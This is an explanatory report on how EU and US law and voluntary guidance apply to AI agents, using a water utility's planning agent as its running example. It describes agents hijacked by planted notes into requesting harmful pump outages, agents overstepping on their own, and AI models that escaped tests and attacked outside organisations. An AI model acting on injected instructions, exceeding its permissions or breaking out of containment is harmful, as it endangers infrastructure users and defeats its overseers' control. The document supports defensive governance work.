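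The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software flaws, released its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. The first three risks are hijacking of an agent's goal, misuse of tools, and abuse of identity and privileges. The rest are compromised components, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust, and rogue agents.

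The list is a good starting point for a half-day meeting where the utility's engineers discuss how each attack might work on their own system. The Five Eyes agencies recommend OWASP's work for this purpose and include the list in their further reading. The list is less helpful for errors that don't involve an attacker, such as a simulation that wrongly shows pump B as available. The engineers would need to add those themselves.

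In *U of T and Vector researchers create AI agent containment guidelines*, Kervin (2026) reported on 4 December on new federal recommendations for restricting agents' access and limiting the damage when something goes wrong. Researchers at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute developed the recommendations.

### Who checks compliance

No inspector checks compliance with most of these documents, so a supplier's statement that it "follows" one may mean only that someone there has read it. To change this, the utility can name particular requirements in its contract, along with the evidence it expects for each.

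| Document | Status in December 2026 | Whom it addresses | Does it name AI agents? | Does anyone check compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes guidance | Published May 2026; voluntary | Developers, vendors and operators of agents | Yes | No |
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 | Published 2024; voluntary | Any organisation | No | Not by default |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Published catalogue | US federal agencies; others may use it | No | Yes, for federal systems |
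| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | Organisations that use AI or face AI-enabled attacks | NIST plans to add more about them | No |
| NIST overlays for agents (COSIS) | Proposed; no draft on the project page on 20 October | Organisations that use agents | Yes | No |
| NIST SP 2400-102 | Draft; comments close 18 December | People who design, deploy, evaluate or govern AI | Yes | No |
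| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published 2023; optional certificate | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | No, it covers AI systems in general | Yes, outside auditors if the organisation seeks a certificate |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Reached draft international standard in 2025 | Organisations that develop or use AI | Its scope is AI systems in general | No certificate |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published European standard; voluntary | Developers, operators and those who control data | Its scope is AI models and systems in general | Not by default; a contract can require it |
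| Singapore's framework | Published January 2026; voluntary | Organisations that deploy agents | Yes | No |
| OWASP Top 10 for agentic applications | Published December 2025 | Developers and security teams | Yes | No |

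## What does European Union law require?

The European Union has no law specifically for AI agents, but several general ones would apply if the water utility were in an EU country. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their purpose. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets security requirements for software and devices sold in the EU. NIS2, a cyber security directive, covers organisations that run important services such as water supply, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks and other financial firms. NIS2 takes effect through national laws, which differ in detail, while the other three apply directly in every member state.

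*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the AI Act doesn't define "agent". An agent still counts as an AI system, because the Act's definition covers software that works with varying degrees of autonomy and produces outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. A July 2026 amendment added "Agentic AI" to an annex, but only in a list of codes for the bodies that certify AI systems.

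### Is the agent a safety component?

The AI Act's most demanding rules for AI systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. These include systems intended for use as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

The July amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changed the definition of a safety component. A component now counts if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of efficiency, automation or convenience doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

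The maintenance-planning agent may or may not meet the definition. Its purpose is to schedule overhauls efficiently, but the mistaken overhaul of pump A in section five would empty a reservoir in five hours, endangering health by leaving a hospital without water. Read literally, the part of the definition about failure could cover many planning tools.

The European Commission reads the category more narrowly in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, before the amendment was final. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the system must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, and the organisation using it must be a designated "critical entity" under a separate directive. The Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists AI that serves as a water-pressure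 sensor among its examples, but excludes a predictive-maintenance tool for gas pipelines because independent safety systems keep working without it.

The gas tool is the closest match to the utility's agent, so the agent is probably not high-risk as long as something else protects the water pressure. The supplier's marketing could change that, because a system's purpose under the Act depends partly on sales material. If the supplier promised in a brochure that the agent would prevent dangerous losses of pressure, it could hardly claim that the agent only saved planners time.

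Under the draft guidelines, human involvement, such as the supervisor's approval, doesn't by itself take a system out of the high-risk class. It matters only as evidence that the system's task is procedural or preparatory, or merely improves work a person has already done. The guidelines also treat linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, so a supplier can't avoid the rules by dividing the work among several agents.

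In some of the Commission's examples, whether a system is high-risk nevertheless seems to depend on human involvement. AI that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, but not if it detects them for an operator to check. A grid company would struggle to tell these two uses apart.

If the agent ran the pumps directly, its classification would depend on what else protected the reservoir. The independent safety controller described in section six would make a failure of the agent less dangerous and might keep the agent out of the high-risk class. Without such equipment, only the agent would keep the reservoir from running dry, and it would be very hard to argue that it was not high-risk. This gives suppliers a useful incentive to keep conventional safety equipment.

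The condition about critical entities is harder to defend. The same agent could run identical pumps at two utilities and be high-risk at only one, because the government had designated only that one as a critical entity. The Act's entry on water supply doesn't mention designation, so a court might reject this condition.

### The dates after the postponement

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendment postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

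| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 17 January 2025 | DORA |
| 2 August 2025 | The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 11 September 2026 | The CRA's reporting duties |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for listed uses, including water supply |
| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the CRA's duties for manufacturers |
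| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

Member states had to apply their NIS2 laws from October 2024, but many were late.

Systems already on the market get a further exemption. A supplier that sells one unit of a high-risk agent before 2 December 2027 can keep selling that type without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. For agents intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030, which could affect a municipal utility.

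The amendment doesn't specify whether replacing an agent's language model counts as a significant change to the agent's design. If it does, a supplier might put off replacing the model in an older agent to avoid the high-risk rules, even though newer models resist prompt injection better.

### What the supplier and the utility would have to do

If the agent is high-risk and the rules apply, the supplier has the duties of a "provider", which develops the system and sells it under its own name. The utility has the duties of a "deployer", which uses the system. A utility that built its own agent would have both sets of duties.

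The provider must design the agent to log events automatically, in enough detail to identify risks and substantial modifications. The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. This minimum is too short for some investigations, because an attacker's note could remain in the agent's memory for longer before anyone noticed it.

The provider must enable people to understand the agent's limits, override it and stop it. The Act mentions people's tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The utility must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act sets no limit on how many requests one supervisor may have to check.

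The provider must also state the agent's accuracy in the instructions for use. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure, and accuracy can mean several things. In the grid experiments in section five, an agent could find a case almost as severe as the worst one while missing most of the others. The utility should therefore ask what the supplier measured and on which tasks.

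The cyber security requirement in Article 15(5) covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. The Act doesn't mention prompt injection by name, but a planted note does exactly this. When an agent oversteps on its own, there is no third party, so the relevant rules are those on robustness in Article 15(4) and on risk management in Article 9. (Nannini and colleagues give Article 15(4) as the source of the cyber security requirement, which doesn't match the adopted text.)

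The utility must follow the supplier's instructions and monitor the agent. If it has reason to think the agent presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities. For infrastructure systems, the supplier assesses its own compliance and signs a declaration. No outside body checks the agent before sale, so the utility should ask to see the test results behind the declaration.

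### When a change requires a new assessment

A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. A change is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

Suppose a high-risk agent was approved in January and then changed as described in section one, gaining a new model, a tool for ordering spare parts and a growing memory. If the supplier's original assessment planned for new models and specified the tests they must pass, switching to a model that passed would probably not be a substantial modification. Switching to an unplanned model that was easier to hijack would be a substantial modification, because it would affect compliance with the cyber security requirement. The supplier would have to test the new model to find out which case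 applied.

If the supplier assessed the agent only for scheduling, adding the ordering tool probably changes the agent's purpose. Since the utility's own engineer added the tool, the utility could become the provider of the modified agent and take on all of a provider's duties. The original supplier would then have to share documentation, known failure modes and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A utility that buys an ordinary office agent and later connects it to pumps could therefore be responsible for an assessment it cannot carry out, so before buying it should check whether the supplier has ruled out such a change.

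For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications. The supplier could specify, for example, that the agent's memory may store how long past overhauls took, but not exceptions to the rule that every outage needs a simulation. The Act leaves open whether an agent has legally changed when it behaves differently only because of its notes.

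Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. The legal text largely supports this conclusion, because a provider can't show that it planned for a change it can't trace, and one stated purpose of the required logs is to identify substantial modifications.

However, the supplier could trace much drift by recording the model's version, keeping dated copies of the memory and repeating January's tests every month. The paper's conclusion applies best to an agent whose model an outside company can alter without notice. It is also of limited use for now, because the paper dates from April and the high-risk rules for infrastructure don't apply until December 2027. The utility's present agent is probably not high-risk anyway.

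### Agents sold as products

The CRA applies to software sold in the EU that connects to a device or network, whether or not the software is high-risk under the AI Act. It would cover an agent that the utility installs on its own servers. It also covers remote processing that the product needs, if the manufacturer is responsible for that processing. An agent that the utility reaches only through a website may fall outside the CRA, although NIS2 covers many cloud providers.

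From 11 December 2027, the manufacturer must assess the product's security risks, ship it with secure default settings, control access and limit the damage an incident can do. It must also list the product's software components and provide security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. A supplier that builds an agent on another company's model may find it difficult to provide updates for that long, because the model's developer could withdraw the model after two years.

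The CRA also requires that products have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale. It defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could effectively use under practical operating conditions. Read strictly, the requirement is a problem for every agent that reads text from outsiders, since participants in the competition described in section two hijacked every model they tried. A supplier could argue that a vulnerability to planted text isn't exploitable if the agent's permissions prevent it from doing anything harmful, but this argument is much weaker for an agent that can approve payments.

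The CRA has its own definition of substantial modification, which lacks the AI Act's exception for changes the provider planned. A planned model update could therefore be acceptable under the AI Act and still require a new assessment under the CRA if it affected the product's security.

### Harmonised standards and the gap between them

The laws state their requirements in general terms, and European standards bodies are writing the technical details. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company that follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. Companies can comply in other ways, but they then have to justify their methods.

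According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the rules were postponed partly so that companies would have access to these standards before the rules apply. According to Nannini and colleagues, only the draft on quality management, prEN 18286, had completed its public enquiry by early 2026. The cyber security draft, prEN 18282, and the drafts on risk management, logging and human oversight were still confidential working documents. The standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of 2026 and planned to let six of the most delayed drafts skip a final vote.

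prEN 18282 deals with attacks specific to AI, including those made possible by an agent's use of tools. A separate programme is producing standards for the CRA. Nannini and colleagues report that it includes 17 standards for particular kinds of product, such as operating systems, browsers, firewalls and routers. None of the kinds they name is an AI agent. They also note that recent classifications of attacks on agents, including the OWASP list in section seven, arrived too late for the working drafts of prEN 18282.

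An agent could therefore meet a general product-security standard, with encrypted connections, timely updates and no default password, and still be easy to hijack with an instruction in a supplier's note. Nannini and colleagues argue that developers should enforce limits on an agent's privileges outside the generative model, as when the utility's maintenance system rejects a second outage request. A standard written for browsers or routers is unlikely to require such limits.

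A high-risk agent that meets the CRA's requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cyber security requirement, but only if the manufacturer's declaration shows that it reaches the level of protection required by Article 15. The July amendment repeats this rule in the AI Act. A supplier therefore can't rely on general product security alone, though there may be no finished standard explaining what else to do.

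The gap is wider for agents that are not high-risk, because Article 15 doesn't apply to them. Their suppliers have only the CRA's general requirements to follow, and must decide for themselves how "limit the attack surface" applies to a language model. Most business agents, including the utility's, are probably in this group.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Commission must now ask for unified standards covering both the AI Act and existing product laws. That should reduce duplicated work for makers of products such as medical devices, but the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) is not one of those laws.

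### Operators of essential services

NIS2 applies to the utility as an operator, whatever software it uses. The directive generally covers drinking-water suppliers with at least 50 employees or more than €10 million in both annual turnover and balance-sheet total. They must manage risks to their network and information systems through measures that include access control, supply-chain security, incident handling, backups and business continuity. Senior managers must approve and oversee these measures and can be held liable for failures.

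The directive doesn't mention AI agents, but an organisation that uses one would find it difficult to comply while ignoring it. The agent's account comes under access control, and the companies that supply the agent and its model are part of the supply chain. If planners can no longer schedule overhauls without the agent, its failure belongs in the continuity plan.

NIS2 is in some ways more useful to the utility than the AI Act, because it already applies and the utility doesn't have to decide whether a planning tool is a safety component. But NIS2 requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures without explaining what those are for an agent, so the utility would have to get the details from voluntary guidance such as the Five Eyes document.

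### Banks that depend on an outside model

DORA has the most detailed rules on dependence on suppliers. Suppose a bank uses an agent to review payments flagged by its fraud software, and the agent runs on another company's model. The bank stays fully responsible for the work. It must keep a register of its technology contracts. Before signing a contract for a critical or important function, it must consider whether it could replace the supplier. It must also consider the risks from subcontractors, which matters if it buys the agent from a software company that gets the model from another supplier.

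The contract must give the bank the right to audit the supplier and to end the arrangement, and must require the supplier to continue the service during a transition period. A large bank may be able to negotiate such terms with a leading AI developer, but a small one will probably have to choose among standard contracts.

For critical or important functions, the bank also needs a documented exit plan that it tests sufficiently and reviews periodically. If the agent reviews 2,000 payments a day and a trained employee can review 50, returning to manual review would take 40 employees. A bank with only ten would fall behind by 1,500 payments a day, so it could not rely on manual review alone as its exit plan.

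A better plan would have a second model ready from a different supplier. The bank would keep its own copies of the agent's instructions, memory and test cases, and regularly run the second model on past payments to check whether its decisions were acceptable. This costs money even if the bank never switches to the second model. DORA requires the bank to identify alternatives and plan how to move to them, but it doesn't require a spare model.

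### Reporting deadlines

One incident can require several reports, because the laws place the duty on different organisations and start the clock at different moments.

| Law and type of incident | Who reports, and to whom | First report | Next report | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: serious incident with a high-risk system | Provider, to the national market surveillance authority | Within 15 days of awareness; 10 days for a death; 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | The provider can complete an initial report later | No fixed deadline |
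| AI Act: serious incident with a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk | Model's developer, to the Commission's AI Office | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | As the code specifies | As the code specifies |
| CRA: vulnerability that attackers are exploiting | Manufacturer, to the national response team and the EU's cyber security agency | 24 hours after awareness | 72 hours after awareness | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available |
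| CRA: severe incident affecting the product's security | As above | 24 hours after awareness | 72 hours after awareness | One month after the 72-hour report |
| NIS2: significant incident | Operator, to the national response team or authority | 24 hours after awareness | 72 hours after awareness | One month after the 72-hour report |
| DORA: major technology incident | Financial firm, to its supervisor | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of awareness | 72 hours after the first report | One month after the latest interim report |

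Suppose the attacker's note about pump 4 works in March 2028, when all these rules apply. The supervisor approves the agent's request, an operator stops the pump, and part of the town loses its water for six hours. At 9 a.m. on Monday 6 March, the utility finds the note and recognises that this is a significant incident. It tells the agent's supplier at 11 a.m.

NIS2 requires the utility to send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If it files the notification on Thursday 9 March, the final report is due by 9 April. If the control room had recognised the loss of water as significant at 3 a.m. on Monday, the first two deadlines would be six hours earlier.

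If the CRA covers the agent and the supplier accepts that an attacker exploited a vulnerability in it, the supplier's early warning is due by 11 a.m. on Tuesday and its next report by 11 a.m. on Thursday. If the supplier releases a fix on 20 March, its final report is due by 3 April.

The AI Act requires a report only if the agent is high-risk. Even then, the two-day deadline probably doesn't apply, because it is for irreversible disruption to infrastructure and the water came back. If a patient suffered serious harm, the supplier would have until 21 March to report it, or until 16 March if the patient died.

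A bank would have to report sooner. If it noticed a hijacked payment agent at 9 a.m. on the same Monday and classified the incident as major at 2 p.m., its first report would be due by 6 p.m. Any of these organisations might also have to notify a data protection authority within 72 hours if the incident exposed personal data.

If instead nobody had planted a note and the agent had requested the outage of pump 4 on its own, the CRA's rule on exploited vulnerabilities wouldn't apply, because there would be no attacker. But the supplier would still have to decide whether the event was a severe incident affecting the product's security. NIS2 could still apply, because its definition of an incident doesn't require an attacker. The AI Act covers malfunctions as well as attacks, but again only for high-risk systems. A control incident that causes no serious harm or disruption may therefore not have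 to be reported under any of these laws.

The Commission proposed a single reporting portal in November 2025, in another part of the Digital Omnibus package, but the amendment adopted in July doesn't include it.

### General-purpose models and the planned investigations

The AI Act also regulates general-purpose models, the kind that agents run on. Developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its availability or withdraw it from the market, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

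The AI Office also supervises some of the agents built on these models. The July amendment gave it sole responsibility for AI systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, made the underlying model, except for safety components of critical infrastructure. If an AI developer sold a utility a high-risk agent based on the developer's own model, the AI Office would therefore supervise the model and a national authority would supervise the agent. The amendment also set out how the office can inspect developers' premises in the EU.

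The first test of the powers over models concerns the attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on outside organisations, described in section three. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was looking into both companies. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office sent formal requests for information after finding that the documents the companies had voluntarily disclosed were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

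Formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg account cited in Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission has publicly confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU.

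Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because it excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which legal experts had questioned in October.

The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data about how a system performs in its intended use. The models did reach real organisations, but the companies had meant to run closed tests, so an accidental escape fits this definition poorly. But if calling a test a "simulation" were enough to keep it outside the Act, a developer with poor containment would be better protected than one that openly arranged a trial in the real world.

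The Commission's case is stronger for any model that was already on the market at the time of the test, since the exclusion covers only work done before a model goes on the market. For an unreleased model, the Commission would have to argue that the duty to assess systemic risks also applies during development. The Act's preamble gives that argument some support, because it refers to a model's entire lifecycle, but a preamble can't override the exclusion in the Act itself. Timing may also matter, because OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines.

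If the Commission loses this argument, the Act's rules on models would not cover a pre-release test that breaks into another company's systems. The victim would have to rely on national laws against hacking, which generally apply only if someone intended the break-in.

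## What do United States regulators require?

The United States has no general law on how companies may use AI agents, so an operator's duties depend on its sector. If the water utility were American and served more than 3,300 people, a 2018 law would require it to assess the risks to its systems, including its computers, and certify the assessment to the Environmental Protection Agency. The law doesn't limit an agent's access. An electricity company with a similar agent could face detailed cybersecurity standards, regular audits and fines of more than $1 million per violation per day.

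Suppose a company that runs high-voltage power lines uses an agent to plan transformer maintenance. Like the water utility's agent, it reads work orders, runs simulations and files outage requests for people to approve.

### How a grid standard becomes binding

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is a not-for-profit body that develops and enforces standards for the high-voltage grid. Industry specialists draft each standard, NERC's board adopts it, and FERC, the federal regulator of electricity transmission, must approve it before it binds American companies. Six regional organisations carry out most audits. NERC describes this system in its April 2024 submission to the Department of Energy, *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*.

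The cyber security standards are called Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, and each covers one subject, such as staff or suppliers. FERC (2026) approved new versions of 11 of them on 19 March, along with four new and 18 revised definitions. The main purpose was to let companies use virtualisation, in which one physical computer runs several simulated ones. AI agents were not the reason for the changes.

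The order took effect on 26 May 2026, but under NERC's timetable the new versions don't become mandatory until 1 July 2028. Companies can adopt them earlier, on one of three dates, the first of which was 26 November 2026. In December 2026 most companies therefore still have to follow the older versions, and an auditor would need to know which set applies.

### The 15-minute test

The CIP standards protect equipment that can affect the grid quickly. NERC's *CIP Definitions* (2024), the final draft of the definitions FERC later approved, covers a device if its failure or misuse would harm grid equipment "within 15 minutes of its required operation, misoperation, or non-operation". A device is covered even if its owner has a spare.

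Companies then classify their systems as high, medium or low impact. Large control centres are high impact. According to FERC, most systems are low impact and face fewer requirements.

The maintenance agent probably doesn't meet the 15-minute test, because its requests concern outages weeks away, though a bad request could still cause a blackout next month. A separate NERC standard requires regional grid coordinators to resolve conflicts between planned outages, but it doesn't cover hijacked planning software. If the agent could open circuit breakers, it would easily meet the test, and the computer running it would fall under the CIP standards.

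In the February 2026 Energy Central commentary *Why not let AI operate the power grid?*, the grid-security writer Tom Alrich points out that the CIP standards don't mention AI. He argues that no CIP requirement applies to a language model that only advises an authorised person, because the model itself has no effect within 15 minutes.

That reading is reasonable for maintenance planning but too broad as a general rule. NERC's guidance on classifying systems has long counted control-room alarms as a real-time function, even though people decide how to respond to them. An AI tool that summarises those alarms during an emergency could mislead an operator within seconds. Many CIP requirements also apply to an advisory agent's computer if the company installs the agent inside the protected network of a medium-impact control centre, because of what the computer is connected to.

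### Background checks for software

NERC's *CIP-004-8* sets the rules for people with access to high-impact systems and many medium-impact ones. Its stated purpose is to reduce the risk from "individuals" who use these systems. The standard works well for a human planner, but most of its requirements have no clear meaning for an agent.

| What the standard requires | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|
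| An identity check and a seven-year criminal history check before access | None that makes sense; the agent has no personal history |
| Security training before access and at least every 15 months | The company can train the agent's owner, but not the agent in this sense |
| A quarterly check that individuals with access have authorisation records | Covers the agent only if the company chooses to include it |
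| A review of all user accounts and their privileges at least every 15 months | Probably covers the agent's account |
| Removal of remote access within 24 hours after someone's employment ends | Retiring the agent doesn't start the clock |
| Removal of unnecessary access by the end of the day after the company decides a transferred employee no longer needs it | Giving the agent a new task doesn't start the clock |

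The account review is the most useful of these for an agent because it covers accounts as well as people. But the 15-month interval is even longer than that of the annual reviews discussed in section seven, and the supplier could replace the model several times between reviews.

The rules on departing staff leave another gap. When a planner resigns, the company must remove the planner's remote access within 24 hours. But an agent the planner set up may keep working under its own account, and the standard doesn't require anyone to take it over. A company could close this gap by suspending an agent when its owner leaves.

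Alrich reports that some well-known grid-security specialists have discussed changing the CIP standards to allow AI on covered systems, and takes this to mean treating agents like people who have passed the background check and training. Alrich opposes this because the grid needs "100% certainty", and nobody can fully audit a language model or be sure that a corrected fault won't return in another form.

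People and conventional control systems don't offer complete certainty either, so that argument would exclude much more than AI. The conclusion about CIP-004 is still right. A background check is evidence of how a person has behaved. For an agent, the company would need to run security tests on the exact model and tools it plans to use, and repeat them whenever either changes. Adding "or AI agent" to the existing standard wouldn't produce that evidence.

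### Remote access "by a person"

Companies must protect remote access to their more important control systems. *CIP-005-7 R2 & R3* (Ferris, 2025) lists three safeguards in the version of the rule now in force: an intermediate computer between the user and the control system, encryption from the user to that computer, and multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password.

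These safeguards apply to "interactive remote access". The older definition covers user-initiated access "by a person employing a remote access client". The revised one covers "user-initiated electronic access by a person using a bi-directional routable protocol", meaning a two-way network connection. Both exclude process communication between systems.

Suppose the company lets its agent read transformer temperatures directly from a control system. At 6 a.m. a new work order starts the agent, which opens a connection without anyone asking it to. The company could call this communication between systems, in which case the three safeguards wouldn't apply. At 9 a.m. a planner asks the agent for the same information and it opens an identical connection, so a person has arguably initiated the access. The risk of a planted instruction is at least as high at 6 a.m., and may be higher because nobody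 is watching.

Auditors can't easily tell these cases apart. ReliabilityFirst, one of the six regional organisations, explains in *Remote Access Advanced Topics* (2019) that auditors can't determine which software started a remote session, so they look instead for firewall rules that let interactive protocols bypass the intermediate computer. An agent that uses a remote desktop, as a person would, may therefore attract an auditor's attention, while one that uses a data interface may not.

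Calling the agent a person wouldn't solve this either. A person might prove their identity with a password and a code from a phone. An agent's program could store both, but an attacker who copied its files would then have both. The short-lived certificates and narrow tokens described in section four, combined with the intermediate computer, are a better fit. The company can require these itself without waiting for a new definition.

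The rules for suppliers are broader. According to Ferris's outline of CIP-005-7, they cover remote sessions by a supplier's "user or system", and the company must be able to see active sessions and disable them. If the agent's supplier runs it from outside the company, these rules could apply without anyone having to decide whether the agent resembles a person.

### When the model changes but the baseline doesn't

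CIP-010 covers changes to the software and settings of high- and medium-impact systems. The version now in force requires the company to record a baseline of the operating system or firmware, commercial and open-source applications, custom software, open network ports, and security patches. Staff must authorise changes to the baseline and check that the changes haven't weakened certain security controls. For high-impact systems, the company must also check for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days.

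This would catch some changes to an agent. If an engineer installed a new program that let the agent operate breakers, the list of software would change and the company would have to authorise the installation. But the list doesn't include the agent's instructions, its memory or a model that the supplier hosts elsewhere. The supplier could replace that model without changing any of the five parts.

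If the company ran the model on its own computers, the result would depend on whether it counted the model file as software or data. Counting it as software would be sensible, because replacing the file can change how the agent behaves.

The newly approved CIP-010-5 gives companies more flexible ways to manage change than relying only on baselines. According to FERC, NERC revised the standard because virtual systems may no longer run on specific servers. The revision addresses software that moves between machines, not a model that behaves differently after an update. A company with an agent should add the model version, instructions, tools and a dated copy of the agent's memory to its own records.

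Exceptions previously required approval, but the new standards let companies decide for themselves whether one applies. Where a requirement contains the phrase "per system capability", a company whose system cannot meet it can use another safeguard. NERC's example is a "black box" device with few settings.

A supplier might also describe a language model as a black box. FERC was concerned about the lack of oversight in general, so it ordered NERC to define when companies may use the exception, require them to report each use, and send FERC a yearly summary. The first summary is due 12 months after the standards become mandatory, which would be July 2029. These reports might eventually show whether companies use the exception for AI, but FERC didn't ask for AI uses to be identified separately.

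### Suppliers and secret network details

CIP-013 requires companies to plan for the security risks of buying high- and medium-impact systems. Under the version in force, the purchasing process must cover matters such as notice of security incidents, disclosure of known vulnerabilities, and checks that software is genuine. It is reasonable to ask the same of an agent's supplier, but a valid digital signature proves only that the supplier released the software, and a genuine model can still follow a planted instruction. The company would have to add its own requirements that the model be tested for this weakness and that the supplier give notice before changing the model.

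Separate rules cover non-public information about these systems that could help an attacker get in, such as security procedures and network layouts. This is a different category from the planning models in section five, although one document could belong to both. Under CIP-004-8, the company must authorise people before giving them access to this information, check at least every 15 months that they still need it, and remove their access by the end of the day after they leave.

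NERC counts someone as having access only if they have "both the ability to obtain and use" the information. With ordinary cloud storage, a company can encrypt a network diagram and keep the key. The storage provider's staff may then be able to copy the file but can't read it, so they don't count as having access.

A language model normally needs readable text, so if the maintenance agent sends a network layout to a model on the supplier's servers, some of the supplier's employees may be able to read it. The access rules could apply to those employees because they are individuals, even though the agent is not. An agent that never accesses a control system can therefore still create duties under the CIP standards.

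### The equipment outside the stricter tiers

NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (January 2026) found that most of the operational technology used to generate, transmit and balance electricity lies outside the high- and medium-impact tiers, though it gives no percentage. A company with only low-impact systems is exempt from CIP-004, including its background checks and 15-month reviews.

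Suppose a service company's agent has remote access to 60 solar farms of 50 megawatts each. No single farm is very important, but together they supply 3,000 megawatts, about as much as three large nuclear reactors. A registered control centre running that much generation would normally fall into a stricter tier. However, NERC found that many power plants have remote connections for outside companies that aren't registered with it, and that these connections often lack multi-factor authentication.

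FERC and NERC are strengthening the rules for low-impact sites. Certrec's *Most Significant NERC CIP Updates for 2026* reports that security controls on suppliers' remote access became mandatory at these sites on 1 April 2026. FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) approves a further revision, aimed at coordinated attacks on many low-impact sites. Both rules could limit what an attacker does with a hijacked agent, although neither was written for agents.

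NERC has been more enthusiastic about AI than one might expect from its standards. In its 2024 comments, it listed voltage control, maintenance scheduling and automatic responses to cyber attacks among the possible uses. It also suggested that AI tools could let less experienced operators do the work of senior ones. NERC called these views preliminary and disclosed in a footnote that it had consulted some AI-generated information to compile the list. The comments record what NERC hoped for before agents were common, but they offer no evidence that such uses are safe.

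The 2026 roadmap is more cautious and focuses on familiar weaknesses. It recommends multi-factor authentication for remote access to low-impact systems, encryption on public telecommunications networks, and faster work on rules for cloud services. None of its recommendations is specifically about AI. The closest item in its list of risks is an attack on AI tools through poisoned training data, illustrated by a hypothetical case in which an automatic system destabilises the voltage.

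In the industry survey that NERC used to prepare its *CIP Roadmap*, this risk ranked 18th and supply-chain attacks ranked first (Buchanan, 2026). The ranking is weak evidence of how much agents matter now, because NERC ran the survey in July 2025, a year before AI agents broke out of test environments. The survey also received only 88 responses, the scores were close together, and 43 responses indicated fatigue with the number of risks.

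By July 2026 work had begun on all three recommendations. The cloud project may matter most for agents, since many of them depend on a model in someone else's data centre. The multi-factor authentication project concerns "interactive remote access". If NERC keeps its definition of that term, which refers to a person, an agent that connects to a solar farm on its own may still fall outside the new requirement.

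### Banks and nuclear power stations

Bank regulators hold a bank responsible for its own operations, including work it gives to suppliers. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation divide the job of examining banks, and can also examine some of the banks' service providers. In their 2023 guidance on suppliers, they ask banks to investigate a supplier before signing a contract and to keep monitoring it afterwards. The guidance would cover a payment agent bought from a software company, but it doesn't set technical limits for such agents.

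Banks also follow guidance on model risk, the danger of making decisions with a faulty or misused model. The 2011 version defined a model as a quantitative method that turns data into quantitative estimates. A program that scores payments for fraud fits this definition well, but an agent that reads the score, emails the customer and releases the payment fits only partly, because much of its output is text and actions.

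The agencies have since been reconsidering that guidance. A bank should ask its examiner whether the current version covers generative and agentic AI, rather than rely on the 2011 definition. If that version excludes agents, the bank would lose a ready-made procedure for testing them, but it would still be responsible for the payments and would still have to manage the agents under the rules on suppliers, information security and sound operation.

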